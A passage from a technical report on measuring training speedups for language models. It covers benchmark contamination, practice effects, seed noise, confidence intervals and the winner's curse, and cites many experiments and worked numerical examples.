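Errors in the measured speedups also limit how far a ladder's results can be extrapolated. Suppose a ladder gives speedups of 1.30 at 100 million parameters and 1.25 at 1 billion, each uncertain by 0.05. The best guess for 10 billion is 1.20, but it could be anywhere from 1.07 to 1.35, depending on the true values of the two speedups. At 100 billion, the best guess is 1.16 and the range is 0.95 to 1.41. The ladder spans a hundredfold increase in compute, and it supports the claim that the method still wins after another hundredfold increase, to 10 billion parameters. It doesn't support that claim at 100 billion, where either method could be better.

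## Keeping training data and test data from distorting the result

A scaling ladder shows how a gain changes with size only if the test is equally fair to both methods. If some test questions appear in the new method's training text, which researchers call contamination, the method's score rises even though it learns no faster. The usual conversion from score to compute then counts the extra points as saved compute. Contamination mainly affects benchmark scores, but loss on held-out text can be misleading for related reasons.

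### How leaked questions become a speedup

If the baseline's benchmark score rises by s points with every tenfold increase in compute, a leak worth g points multiplies the speedup by a false factor of

10^(g/s)

This factor is larger when the baseline's curve is flatter. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained four models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters at the compute-optimal ratio and tested them on a mix of seven common benchmarks. On questions the models had never seen, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 52.1% while compute, estimated as 6ND, rose about 170-fold. That is 4.4 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a leak that adds 3 points looks like a 4.8-fold speedup. On a benchmark where accuracy rises by 20 points per tenfold increase, the same leak would look like a 1.4-fold speedup.

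Bordt and colleagues estimate that including each question once in the training text could add up to 3 points to a 774-million-parameter model's score, though 10,000 questions make up only about 0.003% of that text. In their preliminary experiments, one copy often added one or two points, which was within the margin of error. On this curve, one or two points convert to an apparent speedup of 1.7 or 2.8. A leak too small to detect in the scores can therefore produce a larger apparent speedup than any optimizer gain that Wen and colleagues measured.

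Usually only part of a benchmark leaks into the training data. The last column below shows the case where a tenth of the questions leaked, with four copies of each. The higher score is matched to the clean scores by linear interpolation or, for the largest model, by extending the line between the last two clean scores.

| Parameters | Accuracy on unseen questions | Accuracy on questions leaked four times | False speedup if a tenth of the test leaked |
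|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 1.6 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 1.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 2.2 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 2.2 |

Leaks of this size occur in practice. Bordt and colleagues cite an estimate by Llama 3's developers that contamination might have raised the model's score by up to 8 points on one common benchmark and 14 on HellaSwag.

Leaked test questions can hide part of a real gain even when both methods train on the same leaked text. When every question is leaked four times, accuracy rises by 8.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 4.4 without the leak. A method that adds one point would then be credited with a 1.3-fold speedup instead of a 1.7-fold one.

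### Four ways training text can raise a score

Leakage is only one of the ways in which training text can favour one side on a benchmark:

- **Verbatim leakage.** The training text contains the test questions themselves. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes three routes. Web scrapers collect published benchmarks, some benchmarks reuse public material such as Wikipedia, and a developer may store and train on questions that evaluators send to its models.
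- **Paraphrased leakage.** The training text contains the same problem in other words, or with other names and numbers.
- **Practice on the test task.** The training text contains many other questions of the same type or in the same format, such as multiple-choice exams.
- **Selection by benchmark.** The developer trains small models on several candidate datasets and keeps the one that scores best on the benchmark.

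Nobody defends the first of these. Practice and selection, however, are ordinary ways to build a useful model, and a developer selling a model to answer exam questions should use both. They distort a comparison when a paper credits the resulting higher scores to an optimizer or an architecture, or presents a gain on one kind of test as a general gain in efficiency.

### Experiments that plant test questions

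The cleanest way to measure leakage is to deliberately add test questions to the training text. An early study, *Data Contamination* (2022), mixed 100 copies of a benchmark's data into 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, a far higher concentration than a real web corpus would contain.

Bordt and colleagues used more realistic amounts of contamination. They split the benchmark questions into groups, inserted each group between 4 and 144 times at random positions in ordinary web text, and left out 10,000 questions. They first had to remove near-duplicates, because every benchmark contained questions that nearly repeated another question or revealed its answer.

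Leaked test questions raised scores more when they were repeated more often or the model was larger, and less when the model trained on more text. When models trained on 7 billion tokens saw each leaked question four times, the 124-million-parameter model gained 5 points and the 1.6-billion-parameter model gained 20. With 12 copies of each question, the smaller model gained 18 points when trained at 2 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, but showed no measurable gain at 15 times that ratio.

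The effect of leaked questions fades because models forget them. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies between 1 and 2 times the Chinchilla ratio, then continued training on clean text. At 3 times the ratio, every group of leaked questions still scored higher than the unseen ones. At 7 times, even 144 copies made no difference. But when the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of new clean text, part of the effect remained permanently.

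They also tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, by inserting four copies of four benchmarks partway through its training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, but about 2 points remained on HellaSwag and on PiQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge.

A later experiment found less complete forgetting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted questions in the same early window of an OLMo-2 run, and 144 copies still had a statistically significant effect after five more Chinchilla lengths of training. The smallest number of copies also had a significant effect, but the numbers in between did not. The paper suggests that some groups of questions may have been easier than others. Such differences can cause errors when comparing leaked with unleaked questions.

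*Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) inserted translation examples into the training text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, each trained on 325 billion tokens. According to *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), which reviews such experiments, the leak inflated translation scores substantially, especially for the larger model and for languages with little training text. The difference between model sizes fits the forgetting results, since 325 billion tokens is about 16 times what the Chinchilla ratio prescribes for the smaller model but only about 2 times what it prescribes for the larger one.

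The effect of leaked test data fades as training continues, so leaks are less of a problem for heavily overtrained commercial models than for the models in research papers. A typical speedup experiment trains at or near the Chinchilla ratio, where Bordt and colleagues found that leaks had strong effects. It may also use carefully chosen text for the cooldown, and the model has little time to forget any test data that leaks in there.

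Forgetting also depends on the optimizer's settings. Bordt and colleagues continued one contaminated run with four values of weight decay, and stronger decay made the model forget faster. The best weight decay differs widely between optimizers, as the sweeps for AdamW and Lion showed. AdEMAMix, which keeps a slow average of past gradients, is designed to reduce forgetting. Models trained on the same text with different optimizers could therefore score differently on a leaked benchmark, even if they learn equally well. A mixture of experts might also memorise more than a dense model trained with the same compute, because it has more parameters, but Bordt and colleagues tested only dense models.

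#### Paraphrased questions

Planting exact copies of test questions understates the problem if the training text also contains reworded copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the training corpus of the open model Olmo 3 for text with the same meaning as benchmark questions. It found such duplicates for 78% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and exact copies of half the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. Another summary of the work, *soft contamination*, gives 76% for CodeForces and 100% for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

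In the more realistic experiments, fine-tuning on these duplicates raised scores by 18 to 22 points on the questions with duplicates and by 13 to 19 points on questions from the same benchmark that had none. Most of the gain therefore came from familiarity with the benchmark rather than from having seen particular questions. Subtracting the score on unseen questions, as Bordt and colleagues did, measures only the gain specific to the seen questions, and the total effect on a benchmark score can be much larger.

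### GSM1k, a fresh copy of an old test

Outsiders can't add questions to a company's training text, but they can write a new test. GSM8k is a popular set of school maths word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had human annotators write a matching set, GSM1k, without help from language models.

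The comparison is fair only if the new problems are no harder, so the team checked this. A second group solved every problem independently, and the team discarded those where the answers disagreed. After further checks, the team kept 1,205 of the 2,108 original problems, chosen so that the sizes of their answers matched those in GSM8k. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Under a time limit, people solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8k ones. Two older language models, whose training text predates GSM8k, did about equally well on both.

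The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k at almost every model size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether leakage explained the drops. A model that has memorised a test should assign its text an unusually high probability, so they calculated this probability per character to compare models with different tokenizers. The probability had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop, which is evidence of some memorisation, but there were clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd, a model trained with feedback on synthetic solutions, had one of the largest drops but assigned the test text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training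 text, yet their scores hardly fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have collected text similar to the benchmark or picked the final version of a model by its benchmark score.

Part of a model's gain can be real even if its score drops on GSM1k. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

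GSM1k also misses one of the four effects almost entirely. A model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of school maths problems will do well on both GSM8k and GSM1k, so if neither of two models scores lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, that doesn't show they had the same amount of practice.

### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) directly measured the effect of practice on the test task. They divided 56 base models, which had been pretrained but had not gone through later training stages, into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to describe adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. The models had 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They then fitted accuracy as a function of pretraining compute, with an extra term for the newer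 group that estimates how many more points a newer model gets for the same compute.

The newer models scored 7 points higher than the older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8k. A reader could easily attribute these gaps to two or three years of better algorithms.

The researchers next fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8k. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones only a little. Afterwards, the two groups differed by half a point on each test, which is not statistically significant.

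| Test | Gap before shared practice, in points | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8k | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, rewritten as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, rewritten as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that practice mattered more than leaked questions. In their usual format, ARC and HellaSwag compare the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, and the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models led by over 11 points on the same questions. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. When the researchers switched MMLU to the probability format, the newer models' lead almost disappeared, so these models seem to have been better at multiple choice without knowing much more.

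Heavy fine-tuning might erase real differences between models, but it didn't erase the effect of compute, since accuracy followed pretraining compute even more closely afterward. The researchers also ran the test in reverse by fine-tuning copies of the older models only. This created leads of 8.6 and 22.3 points, which disappeared when both groups were fine-tuned further. The method may still remove some improvements that a developer would want to count, such as a better choice of mathematical text in pretraining, though that would be a data improvement rather than an algorithmic one.

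The same experiments show how large the false speedup can be. The older models began to beat random guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP without practice, and at 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP after 64,000 practice examples. At that threshold, practice on roughly 20 million tokens looks like a 23-fold speedup. Over the whole range, the apparent improvement in the best accuracy at each compute budget shrank about sixfold on MMLU and fivefold on GSM8k after the adjustment.

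Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that practice also explains part of the value of "high-quality" training text. The filter behind DCLM-Baseline selects pages that resemble a popular set of instructions and answers. DCLM-Baseline's compute multiplier was far higher on easy science questions than on HellaSwag. More practice for science questions than for HellaSwag would produce that kind of difference, but so would better science pages.

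Giving every model the same practice before testing requires enough suitable material to even out differences in their earlier training. Such material is easy to find for school maths and much harder to find for tasks like long programming projects. Where none exists, scoring models by the probability they assign to each answer at least removes the advantage of knowing how to answer multiple-choice questions.

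### Why held-out loss can still mislead

Loss doesn't depend on an answer format that a model can practise, and it hardly changes when a few thousand test questions leak into the training data. Most comparisons of optimizers and architectures rightly use it. It becomes unreliable when the models being compared differ in their training text or tokenizer.

A test text is a mixture of domains, such as news, code and forum posts, and a model's average loss depends on their proportions. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.90 on web pages and 1.40 on code, and model B, trained with more code, has 2.94 and 1.25. A is ahead by 0.03 nats on a test text with 5% code, but B is ahead by 0.036 if the share of code is 40%. For the 520-million-parameter model in the earlier examples, gaps of this size convert to speedups of 1.2 to 1.3, so a speedup could be claimed for either model by choosing the test text.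 *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) criticises reporting one loss on a single block of text and offers a benchmark that covers 546 domains. If a new method is ahead on nearly all of them, its lead probably doesn't depend on the mix.

Web pages often appear in many near-identical versions, so a randomly chosen test set may still contain near-copies of training pages. Suppose 1% of the test tokens come from pages that only one of the two models being compared has seen, and memorisation lowers its loss on them by 2 nats. Its average loss then falls by 0.02 nats. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, that is a false speedup by a factor of 1.1 for the 520-million-parameter model and 1.8 for the 35-billion-parameter model, whose loss is closer to its floor.

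Parsers, the software that extracts text from web pages and PDF files, cause a less obvious problem. One parser may leave menu items in the text, while another may break lines in odd places or turn tables into strings of vertical bars. A model quickly learns these patterns. If one token in 50 of the test text is such a trace, and the side trained on the same parser's output predicts those tokens better by 2 nats, its average loss is 0.04 nats lower, equivalent to a speedup of about 1.3 for the small model. A search for copied passages would find nothing, because neither side has seen the test documents. The remedy is to test on text from several parsers, or on text that needs no extraction, such as plain source code.

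#### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Comparisons between tokenizers need bits per byte, and a loss per token converts as follows:

bits per byte = loss in nats per token / (0.693 × bytes per token)

Suppose one model has a loss of 2.72 per token with tokens that average 4.0 bytes, and another has a loss of 3.05 with tokens that average 4.6 bytes. The second model's loss is higher per token but lower per byte, at 0.957 bits against 0.981. Both per-byte figures must use the number of bytes in the original test text. If a tokenizer drops repeated spaces or replaces rare characters, its model does not have to predict part of the text, and dividing by the length of the shortened text would hide this.

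Bits per byte gives models with different tokenizers a common unit of loss, but it doesn't correct for test text that resembles one model's training data or contains artifacts of the parser used on that data. A tokenizer with longer tokens also fits more text into a context of fixed length, which can lower the loss on long documents. That may be a real benefit of the tokenizer, but a team that introduced a new optimizer at the same time shouldn't attribute it to the optimizer.

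### What each defence misses

The most common defence is an n-gram filter, which removes training documents that share a long enough run of words or tokens with the test. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) uses one to check a claim that a new way of selecting training text beat random selection by 2.86 points in a model with 1.34 billion parameters. The paper dropped every test question that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a sample of the training text, and the advantage hardly changed, at 2.88 points. It also removed every matching row, 0.13% of the total, from a training source of 630 million rows, then selected the text again and retrained the model from scratch. The paper concludes that contamination doesn't explain the gain.

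That conclusion is convincing for verbatim leakage, but a 13-gram filter can't find paraphrases. Even a filter that caught every leaked question wouldn't show whether the selection rule favours text that resembles the benchmark.

Similarity filters look for text with the same meaning, even if the wording differs. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) combines exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning to compare 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items. Those make about 5 million pairs, which is manageable, but a pretraining corpus of a billion documents would make over 3 trillion. At that scale, developers have to rely on a quick numerical measure of similarity and a cutoff. Paraphrases get through if the cutoff is too high, but lowering it can delete useful text on the same subject. The paper's comparison also left out the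 reference answers, so it could miss a document that gives only the solution.

Keeping a test private prevents web scrapers from collecting it for training data. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k unpublished at first for this reason, but they had to send the problems to companies to test commercial models. They held back a few extra problems in case the ones they sent leaked. A company can test on its own private text without sending it anywhere, as OpenAI does with code from its codebase, according to Cotra and Denain, but outsiders can't check how closely that text resembles the company's training data.

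Text written after the models' training data ends can't have leaked into that data in its final form, but it can quote older text, and some of it will be close copies of earlier pages with a new date. If the two models have different cutoff dates, the one with the later cutoff has an advantage on recent names and events. The test text should therefore date from after the later cutoff, and a careful team would check whether the gap between the models changes from month to month.

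Tests also become less reliable over time. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, in August 2024 and later stopped using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* describes the test as increasingly contaminated. A speedup calculated from scores on such a test can grow from year to year simply because more copies of the questions are online.

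Checking a finished model for leakage is the weakest option. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) planted 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading test, in the training text and kept another 200 out. It compared each run with a clean one that had the same number of updates and tokens. Without the clean run, an auditor has to compare the two groups of questions with each other. If accuracy is near 50%, the difference between two groups of 200 has a standard error of 5 points. A leak worth 3 points would be too small to detect from accuracy, although it can create an apparent speedup of 4.8 on a flat curve. More sensitive measures, such as the probability of the test text, help but can't remove the limit. According to the paper, its starting model may already have seen SQuAD, so the experiment measures only the effect of additional exposure.

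### Separating better data from better algorithms

The simplest way to keep data from distorting a claim about an optimizer or an architecture is to train the baseline and the new method on the same tokens in the same order. If the text has to change, for instance because a company wants to measure the total gain from its new recipe, the company can train all four combinations of old and new algorithm with old and new data. Comparing only the oldest and newest combinations gives a single speedup, with no way to tell how much came from the algorithm and how much from the data.

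Patel and Han did this on a larger scale in September 2026. They chose a public model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and a smaller number of combinations at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They used the same tokenizer and context length in every run and looked for the best model size at each budget.

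Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain at 10^19 FLOP. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because a formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each collection explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

Gains that add in points do not necessarily multiply as speedups, however. If the speedups of 12.0 and 3.7 were independent, together they would give about 44. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, which is only about 15 over the six years. The share of the gain credited to data or models therefore depends on which improves first. If the data improves first, it contributes a factor of 12.0 and the newer model recipe adds a factor of only about 1.25. If the recipe improves first, it contributes 3.7 and the data adds about 4, so the two are nearly equal. The grid is good evidence that data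 matters at least as much as models at this scale, but the threefold advantage for data holds only when each is measured separately against the 2019 starting point.

The choice of tests may also exaggerate the gain from better data. Most of the ten benchmarks are multiple-choice, and newer collections use filters trained to find text that improves a model's results. Part of the factor of 12.0 may therefore come from practice with the test format and from selecting text that suits the tests. The Pile, a 2020 collection that added scientific papers, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such text hardly helps on these benchmarks. Patel and Han expect that tests of coding or problem solving would give very different figures. Giving every model in the grid the same practice before testing would show how much of the data gain remains.

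One reader objected that the models should have been compared by perplexity. For the reasons above, perplexity would not work for comparing text collections, but it would work for comparing model recipes trained on the same collection, and it would be less noisy than the benchmarks. Using it could also change the result. At 10^19 FLOP, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored below the GPT-2 recipe on the benchmarks, although it had a better loss on held-out educational web text.

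Patel and Han name several further limits:

- Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so they gain more from filtering than large ones. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run would have to repeat many times.
- Many model improvements matter mainly at scale. Some keep training stable or make long contexts affordable, and an experiment at 10^19 FLOP gives them little or no credit.
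- They tuned mainly the learning rate, and expect the real uncertainty in the model gains to be larger than their error bars. OLMo-2 used its developers' published rule for small models, while the other recipes shared one fitted rule, which may have helped the newest recipe.
- Another choice of recipe or collection for each year would change the figures.

Data appears to contribute less when models are compared by loss. One version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues accounts for a factor of 6,930, about twice the total given in the previous section, out of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. That leaves a factor of about 3.2 for data, tokenizers and everything else over eleven years, roughly a quarter of what Patel and Han found for data alone over six. Both results can be right, because filtered text can raise benchmark scores much more than it lowers the loss on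 ordinary text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. If so, the historical figure for algorithmic progress is a poor guide to what a new optimizer or architecture could save on a fixed dataset.

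## Separating a real gain from noise and selection

Even when two methods train on the same text, chance affects which one ends with the lower loss. Each run starts from random weights and trains on the text in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Changing only the seed can move the final loss as much as a new optimizer does. Chance distorts the comparison more when a team tries many changes and reports the best one, because the best result is usually partly due to luck.

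### How much the loss varies between seeds

To measure this noise, researchers repeat one recipe with several seeds and calculate the standard deviation of the final losses. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), *PowerStep* (2026) and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) all report such repeats.

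Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, required eight runs to average below 3.27859 to count as reaching a loss of 3.28. Chance alone should produce that margin about once in a thousand tries, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 0.0013 nats.

| Model | Standard deviation of the final loss, in nats | Typical false speedup between two single runs |
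|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun, 124 million parameters | 0.0013 | 1.01 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, repeated text | 0.0002 to 0.0032 | up to 1.03 |
| Translation models | 0.002 to 0.006 | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| GPT-2 Small with AdamW | 0.0059 | 1.05 |
| 300 million parameters, 200 million tokens | 0.0082 | 1.08 |

The last column converts one standard deviation of the difference into a speedup, using the refitted Chinchilla law and the reducible loss of 0.9 nats from the 520-million-parameter example. The lowest figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model come from only three runs each, and the true standard deviation can easily be several times an estimate from so few runs.

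*PowerStep*, which proposes an optimizer of that name, reports the final loss of every run. On GPT-2 Small, the losses ranged from 2.947 to 2.963 for both the five AdamW runs and the five PowerStep runs, and the two averages differed by 0.002. A team that ran each optimizer once could have found either one ahead by as much as 0.016 nats, equivalent to a speedup of about 1.1x.

The same noise matters more near the loss floor. In the 35-billion-parameter example, where the reducible loss is 0.2 nats, a standard deviation of 0.003 would produce a typical false speedup of 1.13. Large runs may well be less noisy, but few teams repeat them. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that two recent comparisons at 1 to 8 billion parameters, one of them by Wen and colleagues, used a single run per method.

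### Paired seeds and confidence intervals

In a paired comparison, both methods run with the same seeds, so they share initial weights and data order. The researcher subtracts the two losses within each seed and averages the differences. If a seed lowers both losses, the subtraction removes that shared effect.

A confidence interval shows which true gaps are reasonably compatible with the measured ones. For n pairs whose differences have standard deviation s, it is

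average difference ± t × s/√n

where t depends on n. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true gap. Suppose three pairs favour a new method by 0.020, 0.014 and 0.011 nats. The average is 0.015 and s is 0.0046. With three pairs t is 4.303, as *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) explains, so the interval runs from 0.004 to 0.026. For the 520-million-parameter model, that is a speedup of 1.10, with anything from 1.02 to 1.18 still plausible. With six pairs, t falls to 2.571.

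Counting the seeds on which the new method wins is a weaker test. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win on all three seeds a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). With six seeds, the probability of a sweep falls to about 3% (p = 0.03). In *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du (2025) combines paired differences with two resampling tests and presents the combination as a deliberately conservative filter for small gains.

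The benefit of pairing varies widely between experiments. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models on artificial sequences before ordinary text. The baseline's average benchmark score varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, but the gains within each seed were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Pairing helped less in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), which compared 8 and 16 repetitions of the training text on a 520-million-parameter model. In its first experiment, the published losses give paired differences with a standard deviation of 0.018, compared with the 0.024 expected if the runs were unrelated.

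Pairing runs by seed may not remove much of the noise when comparing optimizers. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, changing only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.0076 nats, changing only the data order gave 0.0072, and changing both gave 0.0082. Either change alone produced most of the noise, which suggests that a small disturbance is enough to set a run on a different course. A new optimizer is also a disturbance, so two runs with the same seed may soon stop sharing the same seed-related noise. However, Prime Intellect reports that rerunning one recipe with the same seed changes the speedrun's loss much less than using a new seed does. Pairing requires no extra compute, and the spread of the measured differences shows how well it worked.

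### How many pairs a small speedup needs

For an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes zero, the number of pairs is roughly

n = 7.85 × (s/g)² + 1.9, rounded up

where g is the true gap. In the 520-million-parameter example, a 10% speedup is a gap of 0.0151 nats and a 3% speedup is a gap of 0.0047. The table assumes that pairing cancels nothing.

| Standard deviation of one run | Pairs needed for a 10% speedup | Pairs needed for a 3% speedup |
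|---|---|---|
| 0.0013 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.003 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.006 | 5 | 28 |

If shared seeds cancelled half the variance, the number of pairs needed would fall from 28 to 15. Four pairs were enough for Xin's 3% speedup because the paired gap varied so little. For the 35-billion-parameter model, a 10% speedup is a gap of 0.0034 nats, and detecting it would take 15 pairs if the loss of a single run had a standard deviation of 0.003 nats. Nobody will pay for 30 such runs, so claims of speedups of this size in very large models have to rely on the trend from smaller models.

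An interval can also support a claim that a method doesn't help. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* used three paired seeds to compare a constraint on groups of weights with a simpler version. At the largest of three training budgets, the interval excluded improvements larger than 0.0003 nats. This is far more informative than a finding of "no significant difference", which is likely in almost any comparison if the experiment is noisy.

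### Noise in benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, partly because benchmarks have a limited number of questions. At 50% accuracy, a score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.6 points. Papers that give an error bar usually give this one, which leaves out the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, found that this variation was about twice as large as the usual error bar.

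*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examined 30 benchmarks. On the harder part of ARC, the best and worst of the last 30 checkpoints from one run with 1 billion parameters differed by 1.7 points in accuracy. At the previous section's slope of 4.4 points per tenfold increase in compute, choosing the best checkpoint over the worst would look like a 2.4-fold speedup. In the retest by Wen and colleagues, Muon scored 0.17 points below AdamW on benchmarks, a gap too small to interpret without repeated runs.

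For each benchmark, the team divided the spread of scores among different models (the signal) by the variation between one model's last checkpoints (the noise). They then checked how often small models trained on 25 different text collections ranked pairs of collections in the same order as models with 1 billion parameters. The rankings agreed more often on benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio, with a correlation of 0.79. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this agreement well.

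The most effective remedy was to measure the probability of the correct answer, in bits per byte, instead of marking answers right or wrong. The table shows how often results from models with 150 million parameters predicted the right order under each kind of scoring.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Right order, usual score | Right order, bits per byte |
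|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

Models this small solve almost no school maths problems, so their GSM8K scores predicted the order no better than chance. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints also helped, though less. In another test, averaging this way for both the small and large models raised the share of correct predictions on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging can't remove the effect of the random seed, because all checkpoints of a run share the same seed.

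### The winner's curse

Suppose a team tries fifty changes that have no effect, with one run each, and compares them with a well-measured baseline. The results differ from the baseline only by noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the lowest of the fifty losses will on average be 2.25 standard deviations below the baseline's. With a standard deviation of 0.003 nats, the best change appears to improve on the baseline by 0.0067 nats, a speedup of 1.04. This overestimate of the selected result is called the winner's curse.

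| Useless changes tried | Apparent speedup of the best, standard deviation 0.003 | Apparent speedup of the best, standard deviation 0.006 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.08 | 1.16 |

A significance test doesn't solve the problem if the team applies it to every attempt. With fifty useless changes and a threshold of p < 0.05, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. Dividing the threshold by the number of attempts, which gives 0.001 here, restores the intended error rate.

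Noise and selection also exaggerate real improvements. If the true effects of a team's ideas vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001 nats, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.003 nats, the expected true gain is a tenth of the measured one.

Hyperparameter tuning selects runs in the same way. If twenty settings are equally good, the best of twenty runs will be about 0.004 nats lower than the best of two, again with noise of 0.003. A baseline with fewer tuning runs is therefore less likely to get a lucky result or to find good settings. *GradPower* (2025) tuned the averaging constants for both AdamW and its own variant, and the best results differed by 0.0042 nats. A gap that small between two selected runs is weak evidence on its own. The paper also repeated some of its other comparisons with six seeds, and those repeated comparisons are better evidence for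 the method.

#### Confirming the winner

The simplest remedy is to rerun the winner and the baseline with new seeds and report only the new result. A useless change has an average gain of zero in the new runs, no matter how many other changes it beat. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* did this with six new seeds, and the gap between 8 and 16 repetitions went from 0.524 to 0.509. The effect was so large that selection hardly mattered, but a gain of 0.005 nats might have disappeared.

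Fresh runs protect against luck only if the team can't keep repeating them until one succeeds. Preregistration means writing down the measure, the number of seeds and the rule for excluding failed runs before the confirmation starts. *PowerStep* shows why the exclusion rule matters. On the larger GPT-2 Medium, two of five AdamW runs ended with losses above 6.75. Keeping those runs makes AdamW look much worse, but dropping them hides a possible instability, so a team that decides after seeing the losses can pick whichever option favors its method. *PowerStep* kept them in the averages and reported how many there were.

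Reporting the number of attempts lets readers correct for selection themselves. Contests can also require a minimum gain. According to *record submissions*, a guide to OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, a new record must improve by at least 0.005 nats, with enough runs to show the improvement at p < 0.01. The NanoGPT speedrun has a similar statistical rule. But at p < 0.01, a thousand entries with no real gain would produce about ten false passes, so the number of failed entries matters even when every entry follows the rules.

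### Gains that don't multiply

Papers often present several improvements together, but multiplying their separate speedups gives the combined speedup only if the improvements act independently. Suppose instability early in training raises a baseline's loss by 0.03 nats. A longer warmup and a better normalisation each fix the problem, so each gives a speedup of 1.2 when tested alone. Using both still gives 1.2, rather than the product, 1.44, because the second change has no instability left to fix.

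How much gains overlap varies. For the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the combined gain was little more than a third of the product of the separate gains. But in the nanoGPT experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, the gains from layer normalisation and rotary encoding hardly overlapped. On the smaller model, the product of their separate speedups was 3.44, and the measured combined speedup was 3.48.

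Components can also hurt each other. Prime Intellect removed parts one at a time from the optimizer that its AI agents had assembled for the speedrun. Several had become harmful, and removing them, with some retuning, saved about 20 steps. In the August experiment, the model Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new form of normalisation had made them useless. By contrast, Claude Fable 5 found pairs of changes that were harmful individually but helped when combined.

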